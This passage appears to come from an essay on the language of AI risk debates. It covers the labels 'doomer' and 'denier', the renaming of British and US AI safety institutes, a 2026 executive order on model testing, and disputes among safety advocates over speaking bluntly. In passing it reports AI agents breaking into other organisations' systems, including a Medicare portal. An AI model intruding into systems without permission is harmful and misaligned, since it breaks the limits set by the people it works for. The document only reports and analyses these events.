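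Field focused on beliefs rather than p(doom) figures. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from safety research. They also rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Each respondent then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that somebody could always switch off a badly behaved system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. So experts with very different p(doom)s may disagree more about what kind of thing an AI system is than about the odds of a particular disaster.

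The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concluded that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining such concepts. But the survey does not show that learning about them makes people worry, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read up on it. Also, only one person in ten replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so.

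Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites another survey, which asked for probabilities directly (Alexander, 2026). In 2024 Grace and colleagues polled 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, and over half saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That is good evidence that the worry is common outside the AI companies, but the question combined two outcomes, so the answers don't show how many of the researchers expected anyone to die.

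### "Doomer"

Field described the word "doomer" as name-calling. It turns an estimate into a label for a type of person, and opponents of AI safety campaigners had been moving towards such a label for years. In 2018 Steven Pinker, the psychologist who described the euphemism treadmill, complained in a newspaper article of people "moaning about doom", according to *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018). Later the writer Richard Hanania introduced *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, an email exchange with Pinker, by calling Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive". By then there were two camps, and the name "anti-doomer" came from the nickname for the other side.

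Some people called doomers adopted the word. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, billed a 2025 conversation with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as "VITALIK vs. AI DOOMER". Alexander partly accepted it in a post on why he was "not as much of a doomer" as some. Others rejected it. A LessWrong user called Ruby wrote a post arguing against using it, and Rob Bensinger suggested separate names, such as "AGI eventualists", for people with different views on whether and when to build AGI.

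Bensinger's suggestion addresses a real confusion, because a person's p(doom) doesn't determine the policy they support. Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25% and runs a company that builds the technology. Someone else might put it at 5% and want everyone to stop, arguing that no regulator would approve an aircraft with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. It's unclear whether "doomer" describes either of them.

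David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, applied the word "doomer" to a whole network in November 2025. He argued that public distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" rather than spontaneous. The phrase recalls "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance of generals and arms makers. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism.

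These groups did receive the money, and readers of their publications should know that, but it doesn't settle whether their arguments are right. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to be evidence of a successful propaganda campaign. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have had little influence on what the public fears.

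Sacks's phrase also put very different groups together. Some groups on Weiss-Blatt's map want a moratorium on advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy funds technical research, including at AI companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth and also posed unprecedented risks.

By May 2026, the label "doomer" had broadened to cover government officials who feared cyberattacks. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the journalist Casey Newton reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials who used to sneer at AI safety, and who were now considering government reviews of new models before release. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to the model instead of about 50. Newton joked that the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal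 agencies, but nothing in his column suggests that any of the officials expected humanity to die out.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, warned the same administration in July against basing policy on "science fiction". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* described his target as "AI doomerism". Huang called both the claim that AI would end humanity and the claim that it would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". The two claims need separate answers, because economists will be able to check the one about jobs within a few years, and someone who is wrong about jobs could still be right about extinction.

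Huang added that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", a version of the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it profits when customers buy more chips. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders were promoting much of the campaign to discredit people who warn about AI. He granted that well-funded groups on the other side deserve scepticism too. These disputes over funding draw attention away from the estimate itself.

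In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or passing on others' claims, that people who fear AI are paranoid, fear it only because they are male, and are untrustworthy because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) that he had never called Alexander names, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous.

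The principle is sound, but the word "doomer" makes it awkward to follow. If a scenario is called "preposterous", a reader can ask which step is wrong, whereas "doomer" describes the people who believe in it and suggests they would be gloomy whatever the evidence.

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) treats "AI doomerism" as part of a public mood, and holds that such moods arise from people's answers to particular questions, such as whether human extinction is possible, how likely it is and how soon it could come. On that account, the way to change the mood is to give better answers.

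### "AI risk deniers"

People who doubt the risks of AI also have a loaded label, "deniers" or "denialists". Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, pointed to a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. Earlier, a LessWrong commenter had listed his reasons for doubting that AI would improve itself explosively ("foom" in forum slang), under the heading of why people are "FOOM denialists".

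"Denier" recalls arguments over climate change, and Field draws the same comparison, though he prefers the milder "AI risk skepticism". "Denier" suggests that the facts are settled and that some people refuse to accept them. That is reasonable if the fact is that AI agents sometimes break into computers without permission. It is much less so for extinction, because climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

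The label also fits some of the best-known sceptics poorly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus insists in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, but he also writes that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal very seriously and blames the AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" for making such ordinary dangers worse. Neither man sees the break-ins that alarmed Futrelle as early signs of the end of humanity, though neither denies that they happened.

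### Pinker's case for safety without doom

Pinker developed that position at length in November 2026, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay partly about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three.

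He also remarks that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of an earlier step. The difference is easy to miss in talk of "doom", because the word covers both the arrival of dangerous AI and the deaths.

Pinker's distinction is clearest in an argument of his reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that people who fear AI imagine a powerful machine without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have them. Engineers, he argued, already know to include safeguards. Nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, just as nobody builds any other complex machine to do one thing at all costs, and even his food processor has a safety guard. On this view, AI safety is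 a normal part of engineering, and doom would require engineers to neglect it when it matters most.

Pinker also objects to the way people arrive at their odds, and calls such estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) includes a passage in which he accuses the AI risk community of piling one dubious assumption on another in a long chain of abstract reasoning. Suppose extinction requires five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of about 33%, the top of Alexander's range. Someone who gives each step 60% gets about 8%. The totals differ by a factor of four, though hardly anyone could defend choosing 80% over 60% for a step that has never occurred.

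The arithmetic is less damaging if there are several separate routes to extinction, because their probabilities add up. But then the forecaster has to say what the routes are, and people can give a "p(doom)" without doing so.

Pinker also worries that talk of doom makes people give up. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey can't show that the first belief caused the second. And the people with the highest p(doom)s are hardly passive, since Yudkowsky's institute drafted an international treaty. Still, the reader who compared p(doom) to a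 constant of nature wanted more action on AI risk and worried about the same fatalism.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander had already answered several of these arguments in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Pinker had argued in his September letter that intelligence is not a quantity that can simply keep growing. He said that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his argument didn't require perfect omniscience. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level.

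Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record on AI. In 2022 the two had argued over why GPT-3 could not work out that two trophies and one more make three. Alexander expected bigger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

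Alexander clearly wins this part of the argument, but it concerns how capable AI will become, and a very capable machine need not be murderous. Pinker's point about safeguards concerns the later step from capability to harm, and the events of 2026 are mixed evidence on it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain agents much like the single-minded machine he thought nobody would build, but people could still shut them down. The two men's central disagreement is about whether people could also shut down much more capable systems.

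Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than in vocabulary. Robbins, in a satire written in the voice of Ayn Rand, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want to regulate it. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* argued in 2018 that the two camps should not be so far apart. Judging by Robbins's summary, Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Alexander would also permanently ban minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails to keep up, which only someone who took extinction seriously would propose.

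## From "safety" to "security" in government

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit and used it to launch an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Neither name lasted. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India chose AI Impact Summit for 2026. "Impact" is a less specific topic than "safety", since almost any policy has an impact. A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

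At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance had warned that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer, he also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

### What "safety" meant to its opponents

Vance's complaint was about regulation, but others associated "safety" with censorship. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the American change of name, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was calling "national security" a euphemism, yet he used the phrase himself in the same statement when he promised to keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

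The link with censorship had some basis. Developers also use "safety" to mean stopping chatbots from producing offensive or biased text. According to eWeek, the British institute had set out to "explore all the risks", including social harms. The word therefore covered both offensive chatbot output and human extinction. People who worked on fairness and those who feared extinction often disagreed about priorities, but Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, observed that the new administration had pushed both groups aside.

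"Security" lacks this association but has its own ambiguity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "encoding alignment with human values" as an example of AI safety, and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of AI security. The British institute, by contrast, mostly uses "security" to mean protecting people from criminals and hostile states that use AI. Neither meaning obviously covers harm that an AI system causes without anyone telling it to.

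### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had concentrated on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). But the government announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Both men had reason to present the change as small. The institute's official purpose probably narrowed more than its daily work did.

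In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks he had in mind as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would deal with bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. AI Now, another research group, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that weaknesses in commercial AI models make the models themselves a security threat.

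Loss of control, the danger that worries most AI safety insiders, remained part of the institute's work after the change. Kyle raised it without using the phrase, near the end of his letter, after the paragraphs on weapons and crime. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" if people were not directing them, and that Britain could not ignore such risks.

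The institute also kept testing the most capable models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, May 2026) reported that the institute's tests, like OpenAI's own, showed GPT-5.5 to be almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington. So the new name seems to have protected the institute's work on catastrophic risks, but it did not help people who had hoped the institute would examine bias.

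### The American institute

Accounts differed on what had happened to the American institute. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that President Trump was closing it. The Commerce Department described the change as reforming the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

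The group was right about testing. Under President Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's job still included making such voluntary agreements and evaluating models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would also provide early access. The centre, which no longer had "safety" in its name, therefore obtained access to more companies' models than the institute had.

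CAISI was also to look for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems and to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The word "demonstrable" mattered because an evaluator can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but would find it much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape control.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre was already struggling. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would fill in. In August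 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring in more money.

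Renaming a centre can remove an association that opponents dislike, but it does not provide a budget or a director. The new name may even have weakened CAISI's authority, because if the main problem is security, the National Security Agency (NSA) has a stronger claim to handle it than a standards office does. Kahn describes a dispute in May in which the Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead in testing the most advanced models and the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to the relevant secrets.

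### "Super intelligence"

The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in 2025 in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The AP's headline still called it "the US center for AI safety", 17 months after the government had dropped the word "safety".

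Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Trump explained the name in December by saying "It's not artificial, it's super," according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

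The government now applies "superintelligence", a word insiders need for a particular danger, to products already on people's phones. The new term is grander than the old one, so it is hardly a euphemism in the usual sense. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. As the government uses the word, superintelligence is already here, and the White House has launched a competition for children to explore it. An official who follows the order would struggle to explain MIRI's proposed treaty against superintelligence.

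*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In early December, some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

### "Voluntary framework" or licensing

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, US officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release.

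In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him and wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". David Sacks, who had popularised talk of a "doomer" lobby, had reportedly indicated at official briefings that he would not oppose voluntary testing. But Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks later told Trump the plan would work as a licensing system and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, while executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony.

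He signed a very similar order on 2 June, with a shorter review period. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) never uses the word "safety". It directs officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

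The order focused on cybersecurity and left out most of what "safety" had once covered. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) objected that the order did not address biased decisions in lending, hiring and health care. The order also contains no test for whether a model might act against its developer's wishes.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given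 OpenAI "the green light" for a wider launch.

| What one expects of a licensing system | What the order provides | What happened in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must show officials a product before release | Developers may offer access for up to 30 days | OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 and limited its launch at their request |
| Officials can keep a product off the market | No power to require a licence | The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models |
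| Developers can read the rules | A classified test, and a framework for officials to write | Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it |

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in October on the legal site Lawfare (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). He argued that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because the government was deciding what standards models must meet, who could have them early and when the public could use them. In his view, the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, which made the framework voluntary "in name only".

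His centre is on the left, but people on the right had reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Sacks had predicted much the same before the order was issued.

The case for calling the order "voluntary" is mainly legal. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the order stopped "short of formal licensing", and warned that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system alone, since the order cites no statute authorizing one and courts would have blocked the attempt. Officials therefore had a legal reason to write "voluntary", whatever they hoped companies would do.

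The timing also weakens Conner's evidence a little. Officials had not finished the framework when they acted against Anthropic or made their request to OpenAI, so neither episode shows what happens to a company that refuses to join it. OpenAI had supported voluntary testing in May, before the export controls, so fear of them may not explain its cooperation in June. The Defense Department had, however, been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. But OpenAI did not welcome the arrangement. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's statement that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default".

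"Voluntary" accurately describes the text of the order, but is misleading about how the government treated the two companies. "Licensing" is closer to what they experienced, but it makes the government's conduct sound fairer than it was, because someone seeking a driving licence can find out what the test involves and retake it after failing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter that imposed the export controls "standardless", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Kahn noted in May that the government had scrutinised wider access to Mythos much more closely than wider access to GPT-5.5, though the two models were almost equally capable.

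Just Security also found a problem with the phrase "trusted partners", which the order does not define. The order's 30-day period comes before a model reaches these partners, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order sets no date by which anyone else must get the model. The government and a few companies could therefore keep it among themselves indefinitely, and the arrangement would still be voluntary for everyone with a say in it.

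Some people wanted the government to use compulsion more openly. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order could become a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also argued in June that the government should be able to block unacceptably risky models, with protections against favouritism. Kahn cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which 87% of Republican voters favoured a power to block models that threaten national security.

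Both claims about mild wording have some support here. Hassett made the plain comparison and was publicly rebuked, and the administration then did much of what he had described while calling it voluntary, which fits the candour claim. Sacks reportedly accepted the voluntary version until he considered what it might amount to, then withdrew his support, which fits what the concealment claim says about insiders. The secrecy supports the concealment claim more than the candour claim. A commentator quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most employees of AI companies lack security clearances, so even they could not learn how the system works. If officials had chosen the mild name merely to get the plan past its opponents, they could have published the rules once they had won.

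## The argument among insiders over speaking bluntly, 2023 to 2026

Hassett's plain comparison earned him a public rebuke. By then, AI safety insiders had been arguing for three years over whether speaking plainly is worth that kind of backlash. Yudkowsky set off the argument in March 2023, when he told readers of a mass-market magazine what he expected AI to do and what governments should be willing to do to stop it.

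### Airstrikes in TIME

An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In TIME, Yudkowsky said he had not signed it because it understated the danger and asked for too little. If anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

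A year earlier, Yudkowsky had declined to name the pivotal act he had in mind. Now he named the target, the weapon and the circumstances. He also acknowledged the danger, writing that countries with nuclear weapons should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology, which his TIME article had not proposed. Two days after the TIME article appeared, he explained that he meant a conventional strike, which governments should carry out even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation. He added that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. VICE's headline is closer to his view, because he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing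 a full nuclear exchange. VICE also printed the passage itself, so readers could check it. But at least one LessWrong user also remembered a call for nuclear strikes, and corrected himself only after rereading the TIME article.

Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that Orwell had taught him to be honest about the consequences. He thought people who quoted his call for a treaty as a call for violence were punishing him for being frank. He also distinguished lawful force from what people ordinarily mean by "violence". That distinction works well for countries that sign the treaty, but he conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that striking a country that had refused to join would be "extraordinary". The word "lawful" therefore softens his proposal, because the country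 he proposed to bomb would not have broken any rule it had accepted.

The day after publication, a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that he first asked about the open letter, and she pointed to AI principles the administration had published the previous October. He then quoted "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked if she agreed that this "does not sound good". People laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place", a phrase she used in some form at least five times. She gave a fuller answer about the milder letter, though the reporter had also set up the blunt quotation as a joke.

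Yudkowsky attracted ridicule, as the candour claim predicts, but the discussion continued. Less than three years later, his colleagues' draft treaty included the military option from his article and added rules on evidence, limits and review.

### "Lying is cowardice"

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, turned on the people who spoke softly. Their post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, reports that they had discussed a pause with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, and that too many of them reasoned like this:

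1. It would be great to stop progress towards AGI, but it isn't feasible.
2. So I will advocate something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I voice a belief or proposal that is too extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible things.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour called hiding a belief lying too, because it can mislead people as predictably as misstating the belief. Their report is better evidence than the rumour that "pragmatists" in AI governance were "just not allowed to say it", because Leahy and Alfour had heard the reasoning from the people concerned.

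Taking the first two steps isn't lying. An adviser who thinks only a halt would be enough can honestly support a law that makes companies file safety reports. If a senator asks whether the law will be enough, she can say no, but she misleads him if she lets him go on believing that it will.

Some readers answered that "lies of omission are not lies", as Alfour recounts in *On Lies and Liars*. One argued that leaving something out can't be lying, because the oath witnesses take in court has to mention "the whole truth" as well as "the truth". That may be right about the word "lying", but it does little to defend the adviser. Courts ask for the whole truth because witnesses can mislead a jury by leaving things out.

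*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue on LessWrong, was a more sympathetic reply. One participant had held views very similar to Leahy and Alfour's but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. This participant thought the talk of lying and cowardice was "off" but agreed that people who keep their full beliefs to themselves make it harder for everyone else to be honest. If nine out of ten worried experts talk only about reporting rules, the tenth, who talks about extinction, will look like a crank, even if the other nine agree and nobody has lied.

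### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI renewed the charge of cowardice in the summer of 2025, about two and a half months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he urged people who worry about AI, especially those who work in policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argued that listeners pick up on shame, and will treat extinction as an embarrassing thing to believe in if the speaker does.

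Soares had seen this at a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but even the boldest chose a mild example to suit the official, suggesting that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also argued that hedged communication "smells fishy". In his view, listeners doubt that campaigners who really believed everyone was going to die would ask for annual reports, so they suspect another motive. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that climate campaigners can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. People often ask for less than they want, and few listeners take it as a sign of bad faith. Soares's argument works better against campaigners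 who never mention the larger fear.

In the comments, Soares gave examples of what he meant. He approved of telling someone "this is your most likely cause of death" if the speaker believes it. He also approved of an AI developer saying that all AI companies should ideally be shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares thought the developer's conduct might be a bit cowardly, but not the statement. He disapproved of saying that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons, and of asking people to care about a catastrophe "even if" they think it very unlikely.

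These last two sentences count as cowardly only if the speaker mainly fears superintelligence or thinks catastrophe is likely. Someone who worries most about bioweapons could say the first one honestly. Soares's test is therefore useful to speakers, because they know what they believe, but an official listening to them would have to ask further questions to apply it.

A reader also noticed that speakers in the good examples mostly say what they think, while those in the bad ones press the listener to agree. It is harder to disagree with someone who says "we can all agree" than with someone who says "I don't think humanity should be doing it".

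Soares objected to the word "risks", which he thought suggested remote possibilities. If a car is hurtling towards a cliff, he wrote, it is a bit cowardly to propose a talk about "gravity risks" instead of shouting "STOP". He made a similar complaint about the phrase "help mitigate extreme risks", because it lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny one day and large the next. This gives the speaker the same deniability as a driver who hints at a bribe.

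Another reader noticed that when its authors discussed *AI 2027*, they used mild phrases such as "it could move against humans". *AI 2027* had already described the killing month by month, so they can't have been hiding it. People seem to keep using mild language even when it protects nobody.

### The endorsements

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky had not softened the book, and readers liked it more than he had expected. Soares was open about whom they had asked:

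- They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time.
- They had a high response rate from people they could reach through some distant connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Most of these gave a solid endorsement.
- They got few replies when they wrote to very famous strangers, such as Barack Obama.
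- Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book in private.

The figure for national security is striking, but seven is a small number, and Soares did not explain how he and Yudkowsky chose them. He also admitted that their table of the people they had asked "quickly devolved into chaos". A LessWrong moderator promoted the post but found its argument only "moderately convincing", suspecting that a lot of effort had gone into getting strong quotations rather than a representative sample. Another commenter was surprised that the endorsements were so warm when Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to have done so little cherry-picking. Somebody involved with the book replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even as the best of a huge number, because "you usually just can't find cherries like those".

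The endorsements show that some respectable people will endorse a bluntly worded book. They don't show that blunt wording works better than mild wording, because nobody sent a milder version to a similar group. Endorsers also had a whole book of argument to consider, while a senator's aide may hear only a sentence or two. Politicians and AI company staff, who most needed to protect their standing, mostly stayed silent in public, which fits the candour claim.

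### SB 1047

Soares tested his argument on SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it, but they did not follow this advice. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

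One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been even weaker. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would protect established companies from newcomers. Neither was arguing about extinction, and Soares thought they saw AI as an ordinary young industry facing red tape because nobody had told them otherwise.

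He admitted that the veto could not settle the matter, because both he and his friend could explain it. He and his friends also disagreed about what two later remarks meant.

| Event | Why it might count against blunt talk | Why it might count in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | The bill was slightly too controversial | Politicians did not realise that it was about extinction |
| Cruz asks Elon Musk how real the prospect of killer robots is | Cruz sounded dismissive | Cruz had at least begun to think about the main danger |
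| Vance says he doesn't know if the US could pause AI, because China might not | Vance seemed intent on a race | Vance was discussing the real problem |

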